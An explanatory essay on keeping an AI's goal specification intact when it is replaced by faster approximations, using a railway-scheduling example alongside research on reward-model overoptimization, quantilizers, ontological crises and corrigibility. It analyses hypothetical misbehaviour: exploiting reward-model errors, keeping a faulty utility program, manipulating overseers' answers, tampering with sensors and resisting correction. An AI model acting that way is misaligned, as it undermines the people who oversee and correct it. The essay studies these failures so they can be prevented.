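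The paper is mainly about training language models with human feedback. Developers usually try to limit the damage from a faulty reward model by penalizing the system for moving far from its original behaviour. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the behaviour hasn't changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail if the scores are heavy-tailed. A system could produce outputs that score above t with probability c/t, which would add about c to its average score. As t grows, this probability and the KL divergence both approach zero, so the penalty disappears while the average score stays high, even though the system's real utility may be no better than before.

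This result doesn't directly apply to the railway, because a scale from 0 to 1 rules out unlimited scores. But a score of only 0.99 was enough for the ten bad plans to rank above all the others.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two openly available reward models on random text, and one of them on text from a language model. They searched for inputs that would get unusually high scores from one of the models. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, but there were more than 10^2000 possible inputs, so they couldn't rule out rare extreme scores. They doubted that the errors were independent of quality in practice, because other researchers had found that optimizing reward models too strongly does reduce quality.

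### Evidence from smaller reward models

The evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues that closely resembles searching with a fast replacement. A large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) stood in for human judges. The researchers trained much smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher. They then optimized answers against a small model and used the gold model to score the results.

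One method was best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one that the small model scores highest. The gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the small model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with the number of answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

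According to this formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If the peak came at n = 20, the gain would be gone by about n = 9,700. The small model's own score keeps rising, so someone who looked only at that score would not notice the decline.

Making the small models larger or training them on more data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to train on, they were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues argued that random noise couldn't explain the fall in the gold score, since noise of the kind in their formula would only slow the score's rise. They attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. They also warned that their language models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, so the pattern may not hold for stronger systems.

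Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the kind of curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits methods that don't train a separate reward model. In course slides on training with human feedback, Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

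The new question in 2026 was how hard a system should optimize, given the amount of data behind its reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and small models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Increasing M from 1,000 to 1,000,000 doubles log M, so if data is the limiting factor, the gain rises by only about 41 per cent. They recommend letting K grow with log M. If K grows more slowly, the system misses possible improvements, and if it grows faster, the system risks over-optimizing.

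For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1. This suggests that if the railway's designers fit a replacement to comparisons with the original, making the search a thousand times larger may bring little benefit unless they also make many more comparisons. The theory behind the formula assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so it may be too pessimistic for a utility program with a regular structure. The limit doesn't apply to a program that the designers have proved equivalent to the original.

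Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a related model to study how much information a safe objective must contain. If the agent can achieve any particular outcome in at most one environment in a million, the designers need roughly a million times as much information as it takes to identify one safe outcome. They don't know which outcomes will be possible, so they must in effect describe a long list of alternatives. Under these conditions, an agent that acts at random does little harm, while a highly capable agent with a simpler objective causes a catastrophe. But the paper also proves that limited optimization of an imperfect objective can do better than no optimization, a result called Goldilocks' Law.

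These studies assume that the agent has only the imperfect measure. A machine that replaces its utility program may still have the original, and if so, it can run the original on the plans that matter most to check their scores.

### Faults in the hardware

The original can also return false scores if the hardware is faulty. For instance, rapidly changing the memory cells on either side of another cell can change the value stored in it. Engineers call this weakness row hammer, and attackers exploit it.

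In a forum debate, one participant worried that a powerful AI might find an input that triggered such a fault in its utility program. Even if the specification were correct and the code unchanged, the program could return 999,999,999 for one strange possible world. An AI that chose the highest-scoring plan would then try to bring about that world.

A critic replied that the AI would want to repair such a fault. If the AI compared a future in which it ran the faulty program with one in which it ran a repaired version, the faulty program would score both correctly, because it fails only on the strange world. The AI would therefore prefer the repair. The first participant agreed, but only if the AI thought of the repair before it found the strange world. After that, the faulty program would score the strange world so highly that the AI would prefer to keep the fault and pursue that world.

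The first participant also said that every planning method he knew used the program as it actually ran, so none was protected against such faults. Another critic replied that an ordinary search wouldn't look for them. It calls the program and receives only the scores, while the faults depend on the state and history of the memory chips. To target the faults, the search would need information about the hardware or the machine code.

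Both points are partly right. A search that uses only scores can trigger a fault by accident, but it can steer towards one only if nearby inputs also give unusually high scores. Suppose one call in 10^12 triggers a memory fault that produces a false high score. At 86.4 million calls a day, the probability of this happening within a year is about 3 per cent. The original makes a thousand times fewer calls, so its probability would be about 0.003 per cent. These figures no longer apply if the search can read the code and reason about the hardware, because it may then be able to construct an input that triggers a fault.

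Other participants thought hardware faults were a small part of the total risk, because software usually contains far more mistakes than hardware. The critics also suggested checking for corrupted data and using several copies of the program, each compiled with a different random layout of code and data. A memory fault that affected one copy would probably not affect the others in the same way.

The main disagreement was therefore about whether the AI's search would find the fault before the AI fixed it. The first participant thought a machine might be very good at finding high-scoring inputs long before it thought about hardware reliability. A more capable AI may be faster at both, so intelligence alone doesn't settle the question. The designers can largely settle it by adding the protections before the first search. They could, for example, treat any score outside the range from 0 to 1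 as a failure and score the winning plan again on a different type of computer.

### Rescoring the best plans

The machine can catch false high scores more easily if it rescores the highest-scoring plans with the original computation before acting. Rescoring 1,000 plans takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. In the example, the ten bad plans drop from 0.99 to 0.2, so the machine chooses the plan worth 0.95.

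The machine may not need all 1,000 checks. If the designers know that the replacement never scores a plan too low, the machine can check the plans from the highest score down. The ten bad plans fail, and the eleventh gets 0.95 from both programs. No later plan can be worth more than 0.95, so the machine can stop after 11 seconds. If the replacement's scores could be up to 0.02 too low, the machine would have to continue until the next score was 0.93 or less.

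If the replacement overrated thousands of plans, all 1,000 finalists could be bad. The original would then give them all low scores, so the designers would at least learn of the problem and could use these scores to correct the replacement and search again. Gao and colleagues analysed a similar process, in which developers collect new human judgements and retrain the reward model in k rounds. They calculated that the final quality would rise by β · d · log k, but only if α and β stayed the same from round to round.

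Rescoring doesn't help with plans that the replacement wrongly rejects. If the replacement gives 0 to every plan with a ferry, none of them will reach the final 1,000, even if one is worth 0.99, and the original's scores for the finalists will look normal. The designers can look for such errors by running the original on a sample of rejected plans, including some from each rare category. They could also run a small separate search with the original for part of the day.

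Rescoring takes longer for timetables, since the original can check only 100 of them in a day.

### Searching less hard

If there is no time to run the original computation, the agent can choose at random from the high-scoring options instead of always taking the highest. Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that does this, called a quantilizer. Its designers choose a probability distribution over options that they trust to have a low average error. The agent keeps only the top fraction q by score, such as the best few per cent, and draws its choice at random from those.

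If the average overestimate in the trusted distribution is c, the average overestimate for the agent's choice is at most c/q. It reaches that limit when all the overestimated options are in the top fraction q. For the railway, the top 1 per cent contains 864,000 plans, including the ten bad ones, so the machine would choose a bad one with a probability of one in 86,400.

Random tests are more useful when the agent picks a plan at random from the top-scoring 1 per cent. If the tests show with 95 per cent confidence that the replacement is wrong on fewer than three plans in a million, the chance of picking one of those plans is at most three in 10,000. If the agent instead searches for the highest-scoring plan, the same tests give no useful limit on that chance.

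The loss depends on how common good plans are. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.95, the top 1 per cent averages about 0.945, so the machine loses very little. But if only 1,000 plans are worth 0.95 and the rest are worth 0.5, the machine will almost certainly get 0.5.

Making q smaller improves the expected result until bad plans start to dominate. If the machine chose from the top 86 plans in the example, it would have a 12 per cent chance of picking one of the ten bad ones. *Embedded Agency* warns that designers could keep reducing q because performance seems to improve, until the system suddenly fails. It also points out that someone has to find the trusted distribution and decide how much risk is acceptable. A quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilizers, so it may lose this protection when it rewrites itself.

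### Several independent programs

The designers could also write two fast programs using different methods and have the machine use the lower of their scores. If each program overrated ten plans at random among the 86.4 million, the chance that both overrated even one of the same plans would be about one in a million. But the machine could then score only half as many plans in the same time, and it would reject a good plan if either program scored it too low.

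The programs' errors may not be independent, because two programmers are likely to make mistakes in the same difficult cases, such as a train that arrives exactly five minutes late. A search for the highest joint score favours plans that both programs score too high, so even a small overlap in their errors can matter. Compiling the same source code in several ways protects against some memory faults and compiler errors, but every version will still contain the programmer's mistakes. If both programs use the same faulty formula for crowded platforms, they will give the same wrong score, and the machine will have to compare it with the original's score to find the error.

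## When the original specification is itself uncertain

Checking a replacement against the original utility computation and using the original to rescore the best plans both assume that the original gives the right scores. This assumption can fail even without a programming mistake. The designers may have an exact specification that no computer can run, so they have no original to check against. They may have one that runs but leaves out something they care about. Or the agent may learn that the world works differently from what the designers assumed, so that the terms of the specification no longer refer to anything.

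### A definition that nobody can run

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines a goal that is mathematically precise but far too large to compute. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for describing a process that would work out what is good, instead of stating it directly. Christiano didn't think his definition solved the problem of controlling AI, but he knew of no earlier precise goal that an AI could pursue without obviously terrible results.

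The definition starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain, which a brute-force search would fit to brain scans. It connects the simulated person to an imaginary computer with unlimited power. In the discussion of his short forum post *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, Christiano explains that the person might begin by creating a pleasant place to work and some colleagues, and could then take as long as necessary to decide what should be done. The process ends by outputting a number, the utility, which the AI tries to maximize. The process can include a simulation of the AI, so the number can depend on what the AI does.

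No real computer could run this process, but the AI can still reason about the result. For example, it could conclude that the process would give torture a low number, because a person who thought about it would object. One commenter worried that the AI might try to run the process anyway and use up the universe's resources. An AI with this goal would have an even stronger reason than the railway machine to look for a way to estimate its utility with less computation.

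A later proposal, QACI (short for question-answer counterfactual interval), defines the process in more detail. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, build a formula that works roughly like this:

1. The designers store a long string of bits on a computer.
2. The formula covers all possible universes that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and locates this string within them.
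3. In each place, it replaces the string with a question of the same length, such as a request for a good way to score actions.
4. It follows what would happen next and reads the answer that eventually appears, which carries a signature to make it recognizable.
5. It treats the answer as a piece of mathematics that scores actions, and combines the scores from all the places it found.

The AI outputs the action it guesses will score best. Since the formula scores actions and not outcomes, a checker would have to compare two programs by the scores they give to actions.

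Taken literally, the formula requires the whole history of the universe. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake replies that people often make reasonable guesses about things they can't compute. Computing whether someone in a room is thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle would require simulating everything that led up to that moment, but anyone can guess which is more likely. In Leake's design, the formula has one fixed value, and all the logical uncertainty is in the AI's guesses about that value, which can improve.

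### Checking a program without the right answers

The railway's designers can compute the original's score for any day in one second. With Christiano's or Leake's definition, nobody will ever see the correct score, so a checker can't tell whether a fast estimate is wrong by 0.02 or by 0.9. A participant in a forum debate argued that exact predictions of a very long period of human reflection may be impossible to compute, and that it is hard to define a valid approximation without solving goal specification in some other way.

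Christiano replied that the AI can do without an approximate copy of the process by treating the result as an unknown quantity and choosing the action with the highest expected value, given what it believes about that quantity. His Arbital essay *Indirect decision theory* applies this to how good he would judge an action to be after an idealized process of reflection. He expects an AI that is uncertain about that judgment to act sensibly, as a person would.

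This is a reasonable rule for choosing actions, but it doesn't show whether two programs are equivalent. They may give different estimates of what the same definition implies, and the designers can't use the definition to determine which is more accurate. They can test both programs on easier questions, such as what real people will say after thinking for a day, but a program that predicts those answers well may still be wrong about the result of a million years of thought.

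The AI may not even be able to form useful beliefs about the definition. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined replacing the definition's brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can practically recover the data. The definition would first search for the scans that match the code, so its value would stay the same. People would still expect it to rate torture as bad, but an AI that studied only the formula couldn't work this out. Christiano answered that the AI could use people's ability to predict each other, for instance by asking them. The commenter doubted that the AI would know what to ask, or that anyone could answer in terms it understood, since nobody can define torture formally. Years later, Christiano described the same problem as a basic concern about his 2012 definition.

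One kind of definition allows a partial check. In *implementing our considered judgment*, J is a program that answers questions, and R[J] is the set of answers a person would give after thinking for a few days while able to consult J. If J and R[J] are the same, further thought changes nothing, and J reflects the person's considered judgement. A checker can test this without knowing the final answers, by picking questions at random, giving the person time to think with J's help, and comparing the person's answers with J's. At two days a question, one person could complete about 180 tests a year. If J passed them all, the designers could be 95 per cent confident that it would fail on fewer than about 1.7 per cent of such questions.

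However, passing would show only that J is consistent with the person's reflection on it. At least one J always passes if its answers can include some randomness, but many may pass. For example, a person who trusted J completely would repeat its answers, so every program would pass.

### A specification that leaves something out

The railway's specification runs well, but it omits the people left on the platforms. Its designers could add them and still miss something else. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that human values are complex and hard to specify. They draw on thought experiments from moral philosophy and on research into motivation and moral judgement.

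A precise definition can also pick out something different from what its author had in mind. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) examined attempts to define a person mathematically by finding the simplest program that behaves the same way. If the universe has a short description, the simplest program may just simulate the universe, and so not describe that person in particular. A replacement could be exactly equivalent to this definition and still have nothing to do with the person's values. Everitt and colleagues made the same point about their theorem on goal preservation, which is of little help if the original utility function is bad.

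Several researchers have therefore proposed that the agent should learn its goal. Yudkowsky suggested in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) that an AI treat its programmers' statements as evidence about the goal. In 2011, Daniel Dewey described an agent that weights many possible utility functions by their probability. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats a written reward function as evidence of what its designers wanted in the situations they had in mind. The railway's specification is good evidence about ordinary days, when almost everyone boards, but poor evidence about days with crowds on the platforms. A machine that reasoned this way would be cautious about timetables that produce such crowds.

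Even unlimited evidence about people's behaviour may not determine what they want. Suppose a passenger always takes the slow train. She may like the scenery, or she may want to arrive early and keep misreading the timetable. Both explanations predict the same journeys, so choosing between them requires an assumption about how she makes decisions. *normative assumptions regret* calls this a normative assumption. Because no observation could supply it, the post treats it as part of the definition of her reward function. A faster version of the utility computation has to keep such assumptions. If a programmer simplified the part that identifies mistakes, the new program might predict every journey as well as before but give the agent a different goal.

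There may be no correct utility function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says that most approaches to alignment assume such a function models human preferences well, and questions that assumption. In the forum debate, Christiano suggested simple ways it could fail. A person might consist of several interacting processes with different preferences, or might want different things depending on the options available. The other participant replied that people usually regard such inconsistencies as mistakes. Someone who notices a bias in a past decision tends to think the decision was stupid, which suggests there was something the person really wanted. If Christiano is right, an equivalence check can still show that a machine's goal hasn't changed, but there is no single correct goal against which to measure the error in the original specification.

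### When the terms stop referring to anything

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) considers agents that replace their model of the world, and with it their ontology, the set of states and objects the model contains. A utility function that refers to objects in the old ontology may be undefined in the new one, in which case the agent can't plan until it resolves the problem. In De Blanc's example, an agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects.

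The railway machine could have a similar problem. Its specification counts the passengers who arrive within five minutes of the advertised time. If one line starts running trains whenever enough passengers are waiting, those trains have no advertised time, so the original program can't score them.

De Blanc's solution is to translate the new model's states into the old ones and apply the old utility function to the result. If φ(t | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state t, the new utility is

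U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

where the sum runs over all the old states t. To find φ, he looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that lets each model predict the other as well as possible. The agent should be able to translate a new state into an old one, predict the effect of an action in the old model, translate back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The translations should also preserve what the agent's sensors would detect. De Blanc measures the remaining mismatch with the KL divergence and reduces it by hill climbing, which makes a series of small improvements from a random starting point.

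He tested this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor with four places and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can detect only whether it is at one of the ends. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The table shows the best translation from ten runs and the resulting scores. The last column gives the result of applying the same translation to a different goal, standing in the second place from the left.

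| New place | Corresponding old place | Score if the goal is the right end | Score if the goal is second from left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | Left end | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | Second or third, about equally likely | 0 | 0.503 |
| Fourth | Third | 0 | 0 |
| Right end | Right end | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the translation gives the intuitive answer. For the other goal, it gives the middle place about half the value of the second, and it isn't clear whether that is right. The old specification doesn't settle this, because it was written for a corridor with no middle place.

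Hill climbing also settled on several different translations, depending on where it started. If two of them give different scores, a faster program could match the original under one translation and differ from it under the other, so the checker has to hold the translation fixed along with the reference program. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones.

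An agent could avoid the problem if its utility depended only on its own sensor readings, since their format can stay the same when its theories change. But the designers care about the railway, and a machine with this goal might get more utility by tampering with its sensors. Hibbard preferred to base utility on a model that the agent learns. The designers must then write the utility function as a set of descriptions, which the agent matches to parts of its model. The agent must redo this matching for each new model, even if the descriptions never change.

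AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, discusses how an AI might extend its concepts sensibly when its picture of the world changes. Physicists did this with mass when they adopted special relativity. The interview also gives the example of deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. For the trains without an advertised time, the designers could count passengers who wait less than five minutes, or passengers whose whole journey takes at most five minutes longer than usual. Both rules roughly agree with the old one on lines that keep their timetables, so comparing scores on those lines won't show which is better.

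### Does a rough original excuse a rough replacement?

If the original is only a rough guide to what the designers want, it may seem pointless to insist that a replacement match it closely. Suppose the original's scores typically differ from the right ones by 0.1, and the replacement's scores typically differ from the original's by 0.02. If the two errors are independent and average zero, they combine to

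√(0.1² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.102

The replacement makes the typical error only about 2 per cent larger. If both errors always have the same sign, they add up to 0.12, which is still not much worse than 0.1.

The replacement's speed could easily outweigh the harm from its discrepancy with the original. Suppose the timetables' true utilities average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and all the errors are independent and normally distributed. If the machine picks the best of 100 timetables by the original's scores, the true utility of its choice averages about 0.68. If it picks the best of 100,000 by the replacement's scores, the average is about 0.81. Without the discrepancy, that second average would be less than 0.01 higher.

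The argument is right about one small, random discrepancy, but it fails if the discrepancies can grow. If each replacement had only to match its predecessor, thirty replacements could cause a drift of 0.6. Together with the original's error, that would make a total error of about 0.61 if the two were independent and 0.70 if they were aligned. In the example with 100,000 timetables, ignoring the ends of the scale, the machine's choice would then be worth only about 0.57. The machine would have done better using the slow original on 100 timetables.

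Another problem with the argument is that the two errors can affect choices differently. Suppose the original scores every timetable 0.1 too high because it leaves out the cost of running the stations, which is the same for every timetable. This error never changes a choice, but a discrepancy of 0.02 that varies from one timetable to another can. Rare, large errors in the replacement, like the ten bad plans that scored 0.99, also matter even when the original is rough, because the machine's search is likely to find them.

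The designers don't know exactly how wrong the original is, or they would correct it. They can measure the discrepancy between the original and a faster version, so it makes sense to control that error. But if the original is wrong by 0.1, giving up most of the available speed to reduce the discrepancy from 0.001 to zero would be wasteful.

### A frozen average

If the machine is still learning what the designers want, a replacement can match all of the original's present scores and still be wrong. Suppose nobody has told the railway machine whether trains should wait for passengers from a late connecting train. A day on which they all waited scores 1 under the hypothesis that they should wait and 0 under the hypothesis that they shouldn't. The machine considers the two hypotheses equally likely, so the average score is 0.5.

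A programmer notices that the utility program always returns 0.5 for this day, and writes a faster version that returns a stored 0.5. A test finds no discrepancy between the two programs. Then one of the railway's directors makes a remark that is nine times as likely if she wants trains to wait. The probability of the first hypothesis should rise to 0.9, and so should the score, but the new program still returns 0.5. The discrepancy is now 0.4, twenty times a tolerance of 0.02.

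The stored average also removes the machine's reason to ask the directors what they want. Suppose the only alternative is a timetable that both hypotheses rate at 0.6. With no further information, the machine should choose it. If it first asked the directors and got a definite answer, it would be equally likely to learn that the trains should wait and get 1, or to fall back on the alternative and get 0.6. The average is 0.8, so asking is worth 0.2. With the stored average, no answer can change a score, so asking is worth nothing. Even the slightest drawback to asking is then enough to keep the machine from getting the answer that would reveal the fault.

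For a machine that learns, the checker therefore has to compare scores for each combination of outcome and evidence. Dewey's kind of agent computes

U(o, e) = Σ P(i | e) · U_i(o)

where e is the evidence so far, U_i is the utility function according to hypothesis i, and P(i | e) is the probability of that hypothesis given the evidence. The programmer could safely store the separate values 1 and 0, because they don't depend on the evidence, and recalculate only the probabilities. Adding up two stored numbers with new weights takes almost no time. A checker should also confirm that the replacement keeps the same hypotheses and the same rule for updating their probabilities.

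The rule must account for how the machine got its evidence. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, showed that an agent that learns its values may have a motive to influence which values it learns. Suppose the machine will adopt whatever answer the directors give. If they say that trains needn't wait, its best timetable will score 0.95 by its new standard, but if they say that trains must wait, the best will score only 0.70. The machine would then score higher by wording the question so that the directors say trains needn't wait. Armstrong worked out when this problem arises and described an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive. A faster program that left out the indifference could agree with the original on every past answer and still give the machine a reason to manipulate the next one.

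Self-improvement can also damage learning when nobody has frozen anything. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) discusses a 2025 result called the utility–learning tension, in which changes that make a self-modifying agent perform better now can weaken the conditions it needs to learn later. The general guarantees of learning theory hold only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of the models the agent can reach by modifying itself. Without one, a finite number of corrections may no longer teach the agent how to behave in new cases.

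A machine that considers more rules needs more answers to identify the right one. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one rule from about a million (2^20), but if the machine rewrites itself to consider 2^100 rules, it needs at least 100 answers. If a large learned model replaces a utility program, it may match the original today, but the designers may need many more corrections to change how it scores connecting trains. This doesn't apply to a replacement that keeps the same rules and only computes their scores faster.

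### A fixed pointer to a changing goal

An agent that judges every change by its present goal has a reason to resist correction. An agent that judges changes by whatever goal it will have later prefers the goal that is easiest to satisfy, as the hedonistic agent did. In *Updating Utility Functions*, Skalse and Shovelain say that the first agent maximizes its utility function de re and the second de dicto, which are philosophers' terms for two readings of "its utility function".

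Skalse and Shovelain want an agent that refines its goal without having either problem. They suggest specifying a fixed process that produces a series of utility functions, U₁, U₂, U₃, …, each better than the last. In their example, a group of simulated people spends years studying what humans want, then writes down its best guess and some notes for the next group. If the series approaches a limit, U∞, the agent's goal is to maximize that limit. The agent doesn't have to run the process and can learn about U∞ in any way that works.

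This agent has reason to look for information about U∞, to avoid irreversible actions until it knows more, and to resist any change that would make it aim at something else. Its working estimate of the scores can change while the definition of U∞ stays the same, so a replacement has to preserve the definition rather than the estimate.

However, the designers would have to be sure that the process has a limit, and that the limit is what they want. The process must also contain all the necessary information from the start, because if it could ask for a new survey of public opinion, the agent might influence the result. A commenter added that the agent can't act unless it can guess enough about the limit, since in principle U∞ could be anything. For example, if the designers could prove that the first revision changes no score by more than 0.1, and that each later revision changes scores by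 at most half as much as the one before, no score could move by more than 0.2 in total. Nobody knows how to prove anything like this about human values. The same commenter thought that the hardest part of the problem was now hidden inside the process.

### When the machine has nothing left to ask

Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to consult people, but the reason weakens as the machine learns. Suppose the railway machine has become 99 per cent sure that trains should wait. It now chooses the timetable that makes them wait, with an expected utility of 0.99. A definite answer from the directors would raise this to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.996, so asking adds only 0.006. If asking itself lowers utility by 0.01, the machine won't ask.

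This is harmless if one of the two hypotheses is right. But suppose the directors want trains to wait only when the connecting passengers have no later train. Neither hypothesis covers this, so the machine can become almost certain of something false. When a director objects, the machine may conclude that she has misunderstood the timetable, and continue. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned everything it thinks people can teach it, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to let them overrule it.

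Adding more hypotheses delays the problem. The machine could also reserve some probability for "none of these", but it would then need a way to score outcomes under a hypothesis that doesn't specify which outcomes are better. The designers could instead add a way to correct the machine that doesn't depend on its beliefs, such as Holtman's button with its compensating utility term.

In an online discussion, two commenters disagreed about whether such designs are useful. One argued that an ordinary off switch is enough if people can stop the machine, and that no clever utility function will restrain it if they can't. The other replied that the aim is to give the machine a utility function that favors people being able to switch it off. The second commenter has the better case, because a machine that can rewrite its utility program will probably pass through intermediate stages, in which people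 could stop it only with a struggle, before it becomes too strong to stop.

### Keeping mistakes or allowing corrections

*Embedded Agency* uses the term corrigibility for an agent's willingness to accept, or even help with, changes from its designers despite having a reason not to. Preserving the specification exactly works against corrigibility because it also preserves the specification's mistakes. But an agent that accepts every proposed correction can end up with any goal.

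Suppose the present mistake reduces utility by 0.1 a day. A proposed correction would remove that loss if it is right, but would reduce utility by a further 0.6 a day if it is wrong. Accepting it is worthwhile on average if the chance that it is wrong is below one in seven, about 14 per cent. The designers can accept riskier corrections if they can detect a bad change quickly and undo it. If the change would also make the machine resist later corrections, they should demand much stronger evidence.

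To estimate the chance that a change to the machine's utility function is an improvement, someone needs a standard for good changes. The present function is a poor standard because most corrections to it would score badly under it. The future function is also a poor standard, since almost any change would score well under the function it produces. The designers' approval is easier to obtain, but they may be mistaken, or the machine may have influenced them. Their judgment after long reflection would be a better standard, but nobody can compute it.

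The designers can still avoid confusing corrections with speed-ups. A speed-up should not change any score by more than the tolerance, so the checker can apply the strict rule to it. A correction is supposed to change some scores, and whoever proposes it can say in advance which ones. If the railway starts counting the people left on platforms, the scores should fall on days when someone is left behind and stay the same on days when everyone boards. The checker can compare the corrected program with the old one on days when everyone boards, where a change in score would mean that the correction had altered something else. The designers can examine a sample of the other days themselves.

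Drift also depends on which program the developers correct. If they edit the fast replacement and make it the new reference, any discrepancy it already has becomes part of the standard, and drift can build up again. If they edit the slow original and check a new fast version against it, only the intended changes carry over, but they have to rerun the original on all the test days after each correction.
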